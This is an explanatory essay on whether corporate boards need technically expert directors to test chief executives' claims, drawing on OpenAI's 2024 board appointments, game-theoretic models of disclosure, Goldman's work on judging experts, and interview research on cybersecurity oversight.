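# Why a corporate board needs technically expert members to check a chief executive's claims

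## What does a board do, and why would it need technical members?

A board of directors holds the highest authority in a company on behalf of its owners. The directors appoint a chief executive to run the business from day to day. They also set the chief executive's pay, approve or refuse the largest decisions, and can dismiss the chief executive if they lose confidence. To do any of this well, they have to know what is going on inside the company, and most of what they know comes from the chief executive.

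The directors of a supermarket chain can check some of what the chief executive tells them by walking into a shop. The directors of a company that sells a new medical test, or trains artificial intelligence (AI) models, have to judge claims that are harder to check. Some are technical claims, about what a product can do, how well it works or whether it passed a test. Others are risk claims, about how likely and how severe a harm is, or whether the safeguards against it are adequate. Technical directors are board members who can read and question the primary technical evidence behind a claim, meaning the test data and the engineers' reports rather than a summary of them. Those who favor appointing them argue that without them, nobody on the board can tell whether the chief executive is right.

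### How a board works

Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs a great many American companies, a corporation's board manages its business or directs those who do. Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove them without giving a reason. The board decides by a majority of the directors present, usually with one vote each, so a worried director cannot force a decision alone but can ask questions, object and try to persuade the others. In Carrier Management's *How effective is a board of directors at overseeing company executives?* (2016), the management scholar Steven Boivie lists hiring and firing the chief executive first among the board's powers, ahead of pay, strategy and advice.

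Some directors are also executives of the company. An independent director is not an executive and has no material tie to the company or its management. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires most of its listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, and it applies several tests of independence. People fail if they worked for the company in the past three years, or if they received more than $120,000 from it, beyond directors' fees and pensions, in any twelve months of that period. They also fail if they work for a firm whose yearly trade with the company exceeds $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenue, whichever is greater. Owning a large block of shares does not by itself disqualify anyone, because the exchange is concerned with independence from management.

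Independent directors now fill most board seats. The executive search firm Spencer Stuart (2025) found that boards in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had an average of 10.7 directors, of whom 9.2 were independent. The chief executive was the only non-independent director on 65% of these boards and the chair on 39%.

Boards do much of their detailed work in committees, small groups of directors who report to the full board. NYSE rules require three, made up entirely of independent directors: a nominating committee, which finds candidates for the board; a compensation committee, which evaluates the chief executive and sets their pay; and an audit committee, which oversees the accounts. At least one member of the audit committee must have expertise in accounting or financial management, the only professional expertise these rules require. Some companies choose to add committees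 for technology, science or safety, though Spencer Stuart notes that there were none 25 years ago.

Outside directors of public companies do all this in roughly five or six hours a week, and S&P 500 boards meet as a whole about seven times a year. In Spencer Stuart's *Director Pulse Survey* (2024), public company directors reported an average of 242 hours a year and private company directors 148. The National Association of Corporate Directors found a higher figure for public company directors, more than 300 hours, up from less than 250 a decade before (Sikora, *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom*, 2025). Boivie and colleagues, in *Are boards designed to fail?* (2016), doubt that directors in this position can monitor effectively at all. They attribute the problem to how directors obtain, process and share information. One of these scholars, Ruth Aguilera, insists in Esade's *Are boards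 of directors incompetent?* that boards are not "naturally lazy, wicked or incompetent". On this view, directors mean well but don't have the means to do what is asked of them.

### Monitoring, advice and a famous name

Management scholars usually group directors' contributions into three kinds, which Johnson, Ellstrand and Daily (1996), in *Boards of Directors*, call control, service and resource dependence. Control means checking what managers do and say, and replacing them if necessary. Service means giving advice, for instance on entering a market that a director knows from an earlier job. Resource dependence refers to the outside help a company gets through its directors, such as an introduction to a bank, a contact at a regulator, or a director's reputation that makes investors and customers more willing to trust the firm.

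One director can do all of a board's work, but different parts of it require different qualities. *Boards of directors and firm performance* (Hillman and Dalziel, 2003) combined two bodies of theory. Agency theorists, who study what happens when one party acts on behalf of another, had held that directors will monitor managers well if they have an incentive to side with the shareholders. Resource theorists had studied what directors bring to the board, or "board capital". Hillman and Dalziel argued that board capital also affects monitoring, and that incentives govern how much directors use it. If so, a director who has every reason to challenge the chief executive but doesn't understand the subject is still a weak monitor.

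The roles can also conflict. The law professor Lynne Dallas notes in *The Multiple Roles of Corporate Boards of Directors* (2003) that between 1970 and 1980 about 26% of American directors were financiers, consultants, lawyers or employees of related businesses. Companies wanted these directors for their ties, but this compromised them as monitors, because a banker who hopes for the company's business has a reason not to upset the person who awards it.

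Independence rules address the banker's conflict but don't screen out a retired statesman who has no business with the company and cannot read a test report. Such a director meets every NYSE independence standard, yet takes one of about eleven seats on a board that, on the S&P 500 average, fills only 0.7 of a seat a year. Prominent people also tend to be busy elsewhere. Worse, the lack of technical expertise is hard to see from outside, because the appointment makes the board look stronger.

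Recruitment figures give a rough indication that boards mostly look for something other than the ability to read primary technical evidence. Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026) covers 364 new independent directors. Of these, 37% were current or former chief executives and another 27% came from finance. Functional leaders, who include heads of technology, marketing and personnel, made up 13%. While 17% had a background in technology or telecommunications, that describes their industry, not their role. Some of the former chief executives are surely engineers, so the figures do not establish how many new directors could read such evidence.

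Spencer Stuart defends the habit, arguing that a company facing disruption from AI may get more use from a director who has led a business's digital transformation than from an AI specialist. This is plausible when the board is giving advice, because a chief executive deciding how to reorganise a bank around new software wants to hear from someone who has done it. It is much less plausible when the board has to decide whether the software works as the chief executive describes. Much of the disagreement about expert directors arises because people have different jobs for them in mind.

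### The argument about OpenAI's new directors

OpenAI (2024), the company that makes ChatGPT, announced three new directors on 8 March 2024. Sue Desmond-Hellmann was a physician and former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman was a former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo was the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejoined the board at the same time. An earlier board had dismissed him less than four months before, but he had won his job back. The company said it chose the new members for their experience in "leading global organizations and navigating complex regulatory environments".

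Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected to the new board within days. The earlier board had included people who worked on AI or studied it. Mowshowitz wrote that the new one had nobody who could serve as a "sanity check on technical claims or risk assessments from Altman", with the possible exception of Adam D'Angelo, who had stayed on from the earlier board. Mowshowitz also complained that no member could evaluate claims, express concerns or make sure that everyone had the necessary facts. These are separate complaints, because a member who evaluates a claim helps the board only by then voicing an opinion and making sure that colleagues have the same facts.

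Mowshowitz tied this to his view that a board's purpose is to control the company, which means deciding whether to fire the chief executive and who will sit on the board next. He granted that directors also bring prestige and connections, and called this "the trap". Choosing future directors mattered more at OpenAI than it would elsewhere, because a nonprofit then controlled the company and no shareholders could replace the directors. He asked for at least one member other than Altman with strong technical expertise, and at least one strong advocate for concern about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently cripple its prospects.

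Mowshowitz had little evidence about the three people. He had read their official biographies, asked around online and put the question to several chatbots, and he qualified his judgment with "as far as I can tell". Desmond-Hellmann had run product development at the biotechnology company Genentech and helped to develop cancer drugs, so she presumably knew how to read a trial result, though perhaps not an evaluation of an AI model. Mowshowitz also conceded, against his own position, that the new directors had the gravitas that the old board lacked, and he counted that lack among the old board's weaknesses when it tried to remove Altman. Prestige matters because a board with no standing among employees and investors may reach the right conclusion about a chief executive but be unable to enforce it.

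The same worry came up three months later, when OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general and cybersecurity expert, to its board. Joel Burget posted the news to LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, on 14 June 2024, under the title *OpenAI appoints Retired U.S. Army General Paul M. Nakasone*. One commenter described a trend of adding highly credentialed people without technical knowledge of AI. Someone replied that if some of the company's engineers think its latest system is unsafe, such directors won't be able to engage with the arguments or the evidence, and "it'll all come down to who they defer to". The directors would have to choose between engineers they may never have met and a chief executive they appointed and speak to every month.

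Could such directors not simply learn? Another commenter thought that fifteen hours a week of reading papers and training small models might give them most of the necessary expertise within a year. The answer was that they did not have fifteen hours. In OpenAI's tax filing for 2022, outside directors appeared with about three hours a week. (OpenAI has since put a specialist on the board: the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment.)

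### Five premises

Mowshowitz and the LessWrong commenters wrote about one company. The argument applies to boards in general only if five assumptions are true, and each could be false.

1. Technical claims and risk claims reach the board through the chief executive. This is so where executives write the board's papers and choose who presents them. It is less so where directors see raw results, or can ring up an engineer without asking permission. The usual name for the resulting gap between what management knows and what the board knows is information asymmetry.
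2. Directors without technical knowledge cannot test the claims. They can do something: compare this year's promise with last year's, notice an evasive answer, or pay an outside expert to look. Whether that amounts to a test is open to dispute.
3. Technical directors can test them. For this they need the right field, reasonably fresh knowledge, time and access. An expert who sees only the slides is not much better placed than anyone else at the table.
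4. Technical directors who find a problem will speak up. Dallas cites psychological research on the considerable pressure that directors feel to conform to the wishes of corporate insiders. Spencer Stuart recommends "thoughtful collaboration with the CEO" when boards choose new members, so a director may also owe the seat in part to the person under scrutiny.
5. The rest of the board will act. On a board of eleven with everyone present, the expert needs five more votes, from people who still cannot check the evidence.

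The fifth premise usually gets too little attention. When a technical director contradicts the chief executive, the other directors have to decide whom to believe, which is the choice the LessWrong commenter described. They are better off than before, since the dissenter is now a fellow director with equal rights rather than an engineer several levels down. But they are still deferring, possibly to an expert who is wrong.

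A technical director can fail to spot a false claim, fail to speak up, or fail to persuade the board, and these chances of failure compound. If, for illustration, the director succeeds at each step four times in five, the board acts on about half of the false claims it hears (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). That would be a large gain if the board would otherwise catch none, but a small one if its lay members already catch 40% by asking good questions and hiring consultants. The value of a technical director therefore depends as much on what the board would catch without one as on the director.

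### Why independence and expertise are separate requirements

A chief scientist who sits on the board knows the evidence better than anyone else there, and may have produced it. But the scientist works for the chief executive, who would hear any objection raised at the table and can cut the scientist's budget or end the scientist's career at the company. The scientist may also have made the claim in question. An outside lawyer with no tie to the company is free to be unpopular, knows how to question a witness, and will notice if two answers conflict. But when shown a table of error rates, the lawyer will stop asking questions or ask ones that don't test the claim.

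The distinction complicates Mowshowitz's comparison of the new board with an earlier one that had included Helen Toner, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman. Sutskever and Brockman both worked for OpenAI, so they were not independent of the management whose claims needed checking, whatever their ability to check them. By the argument's strict standard, the old board was also short of independent technical members.

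Technical knowledge and independence also tend to conflict. The people who best understand a company's technology mostly work there, left recently, or work for a supplier or customer, so many of them fail the NYSE's independence tests. Sikora remarks that directors also cannot keep adding hours without raising questions about their independence, since a director who spends half the week in the laboratory begins to resemble a manager.

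American boards have generally favoured independent directors over insiders. The average board had five inside directors in 1973, three in 1993 and two in 1998, according to surveys that Dallas cites, and on most S&P 500 boards today the chief executive is the only one. Shareholders gained directors with less reason to protect management, but lost colleagues of the chief executive who knew the business and could in principle have contradicted the chief executive's account. Some theorists whom Dallas discusses consider inside directors better judges of a chief executive for this reason. She also reports a meta-analysis, a pooling of many earlier studies, in which boards dominated by insiders and boards dominated by outsiders were both associated with higher returns on assets. She suggests this is because insiders are good at strategy and outsiders at monitoring, but the finding is a correlation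 and other explanations are possible.

Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015) think a board cannot solve this problem by seating a scientist who has the knowledge next to a lawyer who has the freedom to use it. They name four qualities that a monitor needs, including independence and expertise, and argue that if the four are spread across a board, it is likely that no single director can do the job. The lawyer has to know what to ask, and the scientist has to answer candidly in front of the chief executive. They propose that having one director with all four qualities will predict a board's effectiveness better than the customary measures do, and that having two or more, who can support each other, will further reduce the risk of governance failures. These are propositions for others to test, and they set a demanding standard for directors who spend five or six hours a week on the role.

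## Can a board without technical knowledge judge what the chief executive tells it?

The case for technical directors assumes that without them a board cannot test what the chief executive tells it about the technology. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied this kind of problem with models in which one person knows something, another has to act on it, and the two want different things. No boardroom fits these models exactly, but they help us work out how much a sensible listener can learn from a speaker who has a stake in the decision.

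### Statements the board cannot verify

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel modelled a well-informed sender who makes a statement to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The receiver cannot verify the statement, and the sender faces no penalty for lying. Economists call such statements cheap talk. But the receiver knows what the sender wants and interprets the statement accordingly.

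Suppose a product's readiness is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and only the chief executive knows it. The board wants the size of the launch to match the readiness, but the chief executive always wants a launch 10 points bigger than that. If the board believed the figures it was given, the chief executive would add 10 to the true number. If the board expected this and subtracted 10, the chief executive would add 20, and soon the board would learn nothing from the figures.

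The board can believe a vaguer statement. Suppose the chief executive reports only whether readiness is below or above 30, and the board plans for the middle of the reported range, which is 15 or 65. If readiness is exactly 30, the chief executive wants a launch of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The chief executive prefers 15 if readiness is lower and 65 if it is higher, and so has no reason to lie.

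Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender in their model always ends up, in effect, dividing the scale into ranges and reporting only which range the truth is in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the original proof, but the theorem stands. Crawford and Sobel also showed, under some further assumptions, that the receiver learns more when the two parties' interests are closer. In the illustration, a chief executive who wanted a launch only 5 points bigger could convey three ranges instead of two, while one who wanted it 25 points bigger could convey nothing.

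This is hard on honest chief executives, because one who has a strong interest in launching and a product that is ready sounds the same as one whose product isn't. The board can reduce this problem without technical knowledge by bringing the chief executive's interests closer to its own, for instance by tying pay to how the product performs years later. But many of its decisions are about whether to release a product, and if the chief executive wants a release whether or not the product is safe, the board learns nothing from being told that it is.

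### What a board can infer from silence

Chief executives usually also bring some evidence that somebody could check, such as test results. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because a demonstration would expose a false statement or the law forbids one. A sensible buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable. A salesman with excellent data therefore shows all of it, and one with fairly good data has to do the same, because silence would suggest something worse. The same reasoning applies to each weaker set of data, so the salesman ends up hiding nothing that matters to the buyer.

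Lay directors can be suspicious of a gap in what the chief executive tells them only if they can detect it. Milgrom notes that the buyer in the model can, in effect, verify statements like "I have reported everything I know". But a director who has never heard of a certain test won't notice that its result is missing.

The board also needs to know how many tests the company ran, because the chief executive can show it the same five passes whether there were five tests or forty. Suppose a mediocre product passes any given test half the time. If the company ran only five tests, a mediocre product would pass all five about 3% of the time, so five passes are strong evidence that the product is better than mediocre. If the company ran ten, a mediocre product would pass at least five 62% of the time, and with forty it would almost certainly do so.

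Milgrom also looked at a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Directors who spend five or six hours a week on the job are in much the same position. Their suspicion keeps them from being too optimistic on average, but they still don't know what was in the results they weren't shown.

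A buyer learns even less from silence when a test is sometimes inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2016) models a seller who announces good news but keeps quiet about bad news, and so passes for a seller whose findings were inconclusive. For example, if 75 of 100 products are good and the test is inconclusive one time in five, sellers announce 60 good results and say nothing about the other 40 products, 15 of which are good. A buyer who hears nothing should therefore put the chance that the product is good at 37.5%, although the seller may know it is bad.

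The chief executive may also decide which tests the company runs. Suppose a product has a 40% chance of being adequate, and the board will release it if that chance reaches 50%. The chief executive picks an easy test that all adequate products pass, along with 60% of inadequate ones. A product that passes then has about a 53% chance of being adequate (0.40/0.76), so the board releases it. Of all such products, the board would release 76%, though only 40% are adequate. This can happen without anyone lying or concealing anything, even if the board knows that the test is easy.

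A technical director can help by knowing which tests are customary, how often they are truly inconclusive, and which ones a bad product would fail. A lay director can and should ask for a complete list of the tests and their results, but management will draw up that list, and a lay director may not notice what is missing.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a board must decide whether to release a product that has a 0.8 probability of being safe. The chief executive always says the product is safe, so the board learns nothing from the statement and must rely on the 0.8 probability. If the board accepts those odds each time, it will release about 20 unsafe products over 100 such decisions.

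If the board adds a technical director who examines the evidence, that director might object to 60% of unsafe products and, mistakenly, to 10% of safe ones.

| Out of 100 products | Director silent | Director objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Unsafe | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Probability of safety | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The probability that a product is safe rises from 0.80 to 0.90 if the director stays silent and falls to 0.40 if the director objects. If the board holds back every product the director objects to, it releases an unsafe product in 8% of decisions instead of 20%, but it also holds back a safe product in 8% of decisions.

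By acting on the objections, the board avoids 12 unsafe releases and loses 8 safe ones, so it gains if an unsafe release does more than two-thirds as much damage as holding back a safe product. That is surely true for a medical test or an aircraft, but it may not be for a new colour scheme in an app, in which case the board should ignore the objections.

The technical director can also make a board more willing to release products. If releasing an unsafe product is more than four times as bad as holding back a safe one, a board that knows only the 0.8 shouldn't release anything, because the harm from the 20 unsafe products would outweigh the benefit from the 80 safe ones. With the technical director, the board can release any product the director doesn't object to, as long as an unsafe release is less than nine times as bad. So for products like these, the common fear that a safety expert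 will only slow a company down is wrong.

The benefit depends heavily on how often the technical director raises false alarms. A director who objected to 30% of safe products would raise 24 mistaken objections for every 12 correct ones. A product that drew an objection would still have a 67% chance of being safe, so the other directors could reasonably pay less attention. If they overruled half of the objections, unsafe releases would fall only to 14%. The example also overstates the technical director's value by assuming that the lay board would otherwise catch nothing.

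### Deterring false claims

So far the chief executive has said "safe" regardless of who was listening, but in practice someone who expects a competent check may decide not to make the claim. Navin Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, points out that most theories of communication assume either that people can withhold information but cannot lie, as in Milgrom's model, or that they can lie freely, as in Crawford and Sobel's. A real chief executive is somewhere in between, able to lie but not without consequences.

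Let *G* be what the chief executive gains if a false claim succeeds, and *C* what it costs them if the board catches it, through dismissal, say, or a ruined reputation. Let *q* be the probability that the board catches it, and count telling the truth as zero. Lying succeeds with probability 1 − *q* and fails with probability *q*, so on average it brings

(1 − *q*)*G* − *qC*.

This is greater than zero only when *G* is greater than *q*(*G* + *C*). Lying therefore pays only if

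*q* < *G*/(*G* + *C*).

If the gain from a false claim equals the loss from being caught, the threshold is 0.5, and a technical director who catches 60% of false claims is enough to deter them. If the gain is three times the loss, the threshold rises to 0.75 and the same director is not enough. Deterrence is therefore weakest when the chief executive is desperate. The founder of a company that will collapse without its next round of funding loses little more by being caught than by admitting that the product doesn't work, so *C* is close to zero and *q* would have to be close to one to deter a false claim.

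The technical director affects *q*, but the rest of the board largely determines *C*. If directors respond to a proven falsehood with only a mild reprimand, the chief executive has little to lose by lying, and no amount of technical expertise on the board will make up for that. But directors need to investigate an objection before they punish the chief executive, since in the worked example 8 of the 20 objections concern safe products. Investigating takes time and access.

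Deterrence also doesn't prevent sincere mistakes, because a chief executive who believes a false claim isn't weighing *G* against *C*. Many founders are enthusiasts who have convinced themselves, so the board has to detect their mistakes. Deterrence makes the value of technical directors hard to measure because, when it works, the chief executive stops making false claims, and the technical director has little to object to and may look superfluous.

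### Judging the speaker instead of the claim

A defender of lay boards can answer that people often rely on experts whose work they can't check. For example, patients choose surgeons, and juries weigh forensic evidence. Perhaps directors also don't need to understand the test data if they can tell whom to trust.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) examines how well a layperson can judge an expert. He traces the question to Plato, whose Socrates wondered whether anyone could tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman argues that a layperson who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have good reasons to believe that the expert has some. He finds the philosopher John Hardwig too pessimistic in arguing that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind.

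Goldman's novice faces two experts who disagree, and can draw on five sources of evidence: the two experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of the two experts' expertise, their interests, and their track records. A board often hears from only one expert, or from several who all report to the chief executive, which makes some of these sources much weaker.

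Many statements in a technical dispute are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot assess whether they are true. But a novice can notice that one expert answers every point while the other leaves some unanswered, and may reasonably treat this as a sign of greater expertise. It is not proof, and Goldman warns against being impressed by quick, smooth replies, because well-coached witnesses give those too. In a boardroom, the chief executive has prepared the presentation and may have given it to investors a dozen times. Unless someone in the room can raise the awkward technical point, the other directors never find out whether there is an answer to it.

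Goldman points out that a second expert's agreement gives a board more evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman calls an expert who fails this condition a "non-discriminating reflector". Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and an expert is four times as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. One endorsement raises the probability to 0.80. A second from an equally reliable, independent expert raises it to about 0.94. Further endorsements from people who only repeat the first expert leave it at 0.80.

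A chief executive can easily produce reflectors, experts who repeat a claim without checking it, without intending to deceive anyone. The chief scientist, the head of engineering and the head of safety may all tell the board that the product works because all three have read the same summary. Lay directors can usefully ask each of them whether they checked the claim themselves, and how. Goldman accepts that an expert who has seriously considered what might be wrong with a colleague's reasoning provides some independent evidence, even without a separate experiment. But the board cannot learn from these three what a fourth person thinks if management has decided not to invite that person.

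Directors can look up credentials without anyone's permission. Goldman treats a degree or professional accreditation as a kind of testimony from other experts that the holder knows the field's methods. But credentials mostly help directors tell experts from impostors. They help less when experts disagree, since a chief scientist who overstates a result and the engineer who disputes it may well have doctorates from the same university.

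Interests are even easier to judge. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues, who found that among reports on new cancer drugs, 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may come from which studies companies choose to fund, but either way a novice has good reason to discount the company reports. But directors already know that the chief executive wants the product to succeed. Knowing this gives them a reason to discount all the chief executive's claims about it, but does not help them pick out the false ones. The employees who might correct those claims often have a similar interest, because they hold shares in the company.

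Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only an expert can judge today. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in the next century, but everyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A lay board can likewise write down what the chief executive promises about a product's accuracy or launch date and later compare it with what happened. This is probably the best thing a board without technical members can do, and it takes almost no effort.

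A chief executive's track record is a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. Suppose that one product has a 1% chance of a disaster each year and another has a 0.1% chance. The first has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, and the second about a 99% chance. Ten quiet years therefore hardly help a board tell them apart, though the first is ten times as dangerous. Track records are most useful for technical claims that are soon proved right or wrong, and least useful for claims about the risk of severe harm, where a board's mistakes matter most. A new chief executive or a new kind of product has no track record.

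Goldman's own verdict is "decidedly mixed, a cause for neither elation nor gloom". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply, is more pessimistic. It accepts that laypeople have little chance of settling a technical dispute themselves, but also doubts that assessing the experts will reliably lead them to a better-justified judgment.

Lay directors can do a good deal with Goldman's criteria if they hear somebody disagree with management. A technical director can provide that disagreement. If the technical director says that the error rate looks too low, the lawyer and the banker can watch how the chief executive responds, ask who checked the figure independently, consider what each side stands to gain, and recall who was right last time. This is the situation Goldman described, and it lets them judge the claim much better than a single presentation would. An outside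 adviser might provide the disagreement instead, if management doesn't choose the adviser.

### Would a tougher board hear less?

The argument so far assumes that the board sees the same evidence however closely it intends to monitor the chief executive. Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira questioned this in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). In American and Australian companies, among others, a single board both advises and monitors the chief executive. A chief executive who tells the board more gets better advice, but also gives the board more information it can use to monitor and overrule them. If the board is likely to use the information that way, the chief executive may withhold it and go without the better advice. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can be better off with a friendly board, which monitors the chief executive less and is therefore told more.

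The worked example shows how large this effect could be. With full access to the evidence, the technical director catches 12 of the 20 unsafe products. If a wary chief executive sent the board only summaries, and the director's success rate fell from 60% to 20%, the director would catch 4. A lay board that the chief executive trusted with the full results would do better if it caught 5.

Extra scrutiny can reduce disclosure even when the chief executive has nothing to fear from it. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing verifiable information is burdensome, each person who holds it may disclose less if the listener has other sources, and the listener can end up worse off with better outside information. For example, engineers who would have spent a week preparing a full safety file for a lay board might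 leave a technical director to find whatever seems important.

The friendly-board argument also offers an innocent explanation for some appointments that look bad. According to *External Networking*, companies with powerful chief executives add more directors with connections to the chief executive, even after allowing for the directors' age and expertise. These companies may be saving on search costs or choosing people whose quality the chief executive knows first-hand. Connected directors may also give better advice if the chief executive is reluctant to confide in independent ones. Or the chief executive may simply want an easier board, since the pattern of appointments is consistent with all of these explanations.

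Adams and Ferreira's argument concerns how closely a board monitors, but chief executives also share information to get advice, and a director who understands a technical problem can give more useful advice about it. A chief executive whose product fails one test in twenty has little reason to tell a retired diplomat, but more reason to tell an engineer who may have solved a similar problem. The engineer is also more likely to realise that the product isn't ready. Technical expertise therefore makes candour both more useful and more dangerous to the chief executive, and theory alone does not settle which effect is larger.

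The board can also rely less on the chief executive's candour. It can require that directors receive full test results at the same time as management, and that the people who ran the tests answer directors' questions without the chief executive in the room. Lay directors have enough votes to impose both measures, but they will need somebody with the technical knowledge to interpret the results.

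## What do directors with technical knowledge do differently?

To learn what directors with technical knowledge do in real boardrooms, Lowry, Vance and Vance (2026), in *Inexpert Supervision*, interviewed directors and the people they oversee about cybersecurity, the protection of a company's computers and data against attack. Cybersecurity suits the question because every director they interviewed ranked it among the most serious risks a company faces, yet most boards have nobody who knows much about it.

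The researchers interviewed 20 directors, 11 executives responsible for cybersecurity and seven consultants who support boards. Most of the executives were chief information security officers. The researchers classed five of the directors as experts because they described themselves that way and had at some point been directly responsible for managing security. In three cases the researchers also spoke to the security executive who reported to one of these directors, so they could compare two accounts of the same board.

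In a random sample of 1,000 companies from the Russell 3000, a broad index of US companies, only 14.7% disclosed a director with cybersecurity or related skills, while all of them disclosed a financial expert. The disclosures came from the companies' proxy statements, the documents that shareholders receive before a vote.

That count dates from 2020, and companies have since reported cybersecurity skills more often. *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (Tonello, 2025) found that companies cited cybersecurity experience for 17% of Russell 3000 directors and 27% of S&P 500 directors in 2025. These are shares of directors, not boards, so they aren't directly comparable with the 14.7%, and Tonello warns that companies report these skills themselves. *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (Niemann, 2025) found that 86% of Fortune 100 companies name cybersecurity as an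 expertise that a director has or that the board is seeking, so the 86% may include boards that don't yet have such an expert.

### Same procedures, different questions

Boards with and without experts did much the same things. They heard from the security chief at least once a year and often every quarter, took training, brought in consultants and asked questions. Half of the directors, particularly the non-experts, worried that one of their companies would suffer the next high-profile breach.

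Lowry and colleagues conclude that when non-experts follow these procedures, their oversight is mostly symbolic, meaning that the board does what good boards are supposed to do but does not test what management says. The non-experts worked hard and believed in what they were doing, and security chiefs have little power over a board. Symbolic oversight here therefore does not fit other scholars' explanations, which are that directors want to look respectable to outsiders or that managers are powerful enough to resist questions. The researchers infer that stronger incentives, such as the fear of lawsuits, would not help much, because directors who already think they are doing the job properly have no reason to change.

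Most of the experts said that non-experts ask the security chief either superficial questions, such as "How are we doing?", or reactive ones, such as "Could that happen to us?" after a breach at another company makes the news. Some directors take their questions from lists published by the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) and similar bodies, and one expert director doubted that they fully understand what they are asking. A consultant thought the first question hardly matters, because anyone can download it, and that the important ones are "the second, and third, and fourth, and fifth questions", which depend on what the security chief has just said. Another expert director called the usual exchange "a dialogue of the deaf", in which the security chief talks like an engineer and the lawyers and business graduates on the board nod and say thank you.

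All five expert directors said that expertise substantially affects the questions a director asks, and so did 12 of the 13 executives and consultants whose views the researchers classified. Among 13 non-expert directors, three agreed, eight disagreed and two had mixed views.

One of the eight directors had an expert colleague, and found that colleague's questions perhaps slightly more technical than other members' but otherwise no different. Defenders of expertise can reply that a non-expert may not recognise a good technical question. This reply is fair, but it is also convenient, since it means no non-expert's experience could ever count against them. A neutral specialist could settle the matter by reading transcripts of board meetings, but boards rarely let outsiders see them.

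### Executives who coach their overseers

One executive told Lowry and colleagues that nobody has to explain to an audit committee how a financial statement works. But nearly all the security chiefs in the study spent time teaching directors the basics of cybersecurity, in board meetings or privately. This means the person asking for money also teaches the board how to judge the request. A consultant observed that everyone knows what a fire extinguisher is for, but a security chief who wants to buy software that prevents data leaks may first have to explain what it does and why the board should care.

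Security chiefs coached their boards on how to oversee security as well as on its vocabulary. One showed the board a widely used framework as an example of what a good programme should look like. Another told the board what level of security the company should aim for, which the researchers consider a highly strategic decision. In Lowry, Vance and Vance's *Online appendix for Inexpert Supervision*, a third describes taking an article on the ten questions that boards should ask security chiefs, writing out the answers and giving them to the directors before anyone had asked. The researchers call this circular governance, because the executives decide how the board will oversee them.

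Much of this is innocent, because directors have to learn from somebody, and a conscientious security chief who wanted the board to take security seriously would do the same things. But a self-serving one would too, and a board that has learned everything it knows about security from its security chief will have trouble telling the difference.

Some security chiefs evidently give boards too favorable a picture. One said that a former chief information officer, the executive in charge of the company's computing, had wanted every board presentation to make performance look as good as possible. The next chief information officer refused to show directors any measures that made the company's security spending look inefficient. A consultant had seen talented security chiefs use charm to reassure boards when things were going badly.

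The researchers also asked 33 other security chiefs what percentage of their peers filter their reports to make themselves or their superiors look better. The median answer was 40%, and only one person answered zero. This suggests that some people in the job regard filtering as ordinary, but it doesn't show that 40% of security chiefs do it. The respondents were estimating other people's behaviour. Only 2% of those invited to the survey replied, and people annoyed by the practice may have been more likely to do so.

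Most non-expert directors thought security chiefs were unlikely to filter what they tell the board. One compared them to internal auditors, who have no wish to hide things. Another argued more convincingly that a security chief who wants a bigger budget has good reason to tell the board about problems. This is true, but the same motive may lead the security chief to exaggerate them. A director who can't assess a danger can't tell whether it is being exaggerated or played down.

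### Why non-experts think they manage

The non-expert directors argued that long experience of running companies teaches people to weigh risks, that the company can hire specialists, and that the board can pay consultants to check the specialists' work. One said, "we're in the judgment business, we're not in the expertise business". Another view, held by one of them, was that directors with the least technical knowledge sometimes see business risk more clearly because the details don't distract them. Of 15 non-experts, eight said that effective oversight of cybersecurity doesn't require expertise on the board, five said it does, and two took no clear position. Four of the five expert directors and 12 of 16 executives and consultants said the board does need expertise.

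A larger survey suggests that this confidence is widespread. In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), 75% of about 160 respondents agreed that their board understood cybersecurity well enough to oversee it effectively, and only 27% thought it would benefit from recruiting a director with cybersecurity expertise, though some of these boards may already have had one. In an earlier survey that Lowry and colleagues cite, 577 directors rated their board's effectiveness in 19 areas, and cybersecurity came last. Directors seem to think that they oversee cybersecurity less well than they perform their other duties, but still well enough.

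Boards also have practical reasons not to appoint an expert. Candidates are scarce, and several people in the study were reluctant to give up a seat to someone who could contribute only on cybersecurity. The researchers accept these reasons but doubt that they are the whole explanation, since a large company could probably find someone if it tried. One Fortune 100 company in the study, in an especially vulnerable industry, had recently replaced some of its directors without adding an expert.

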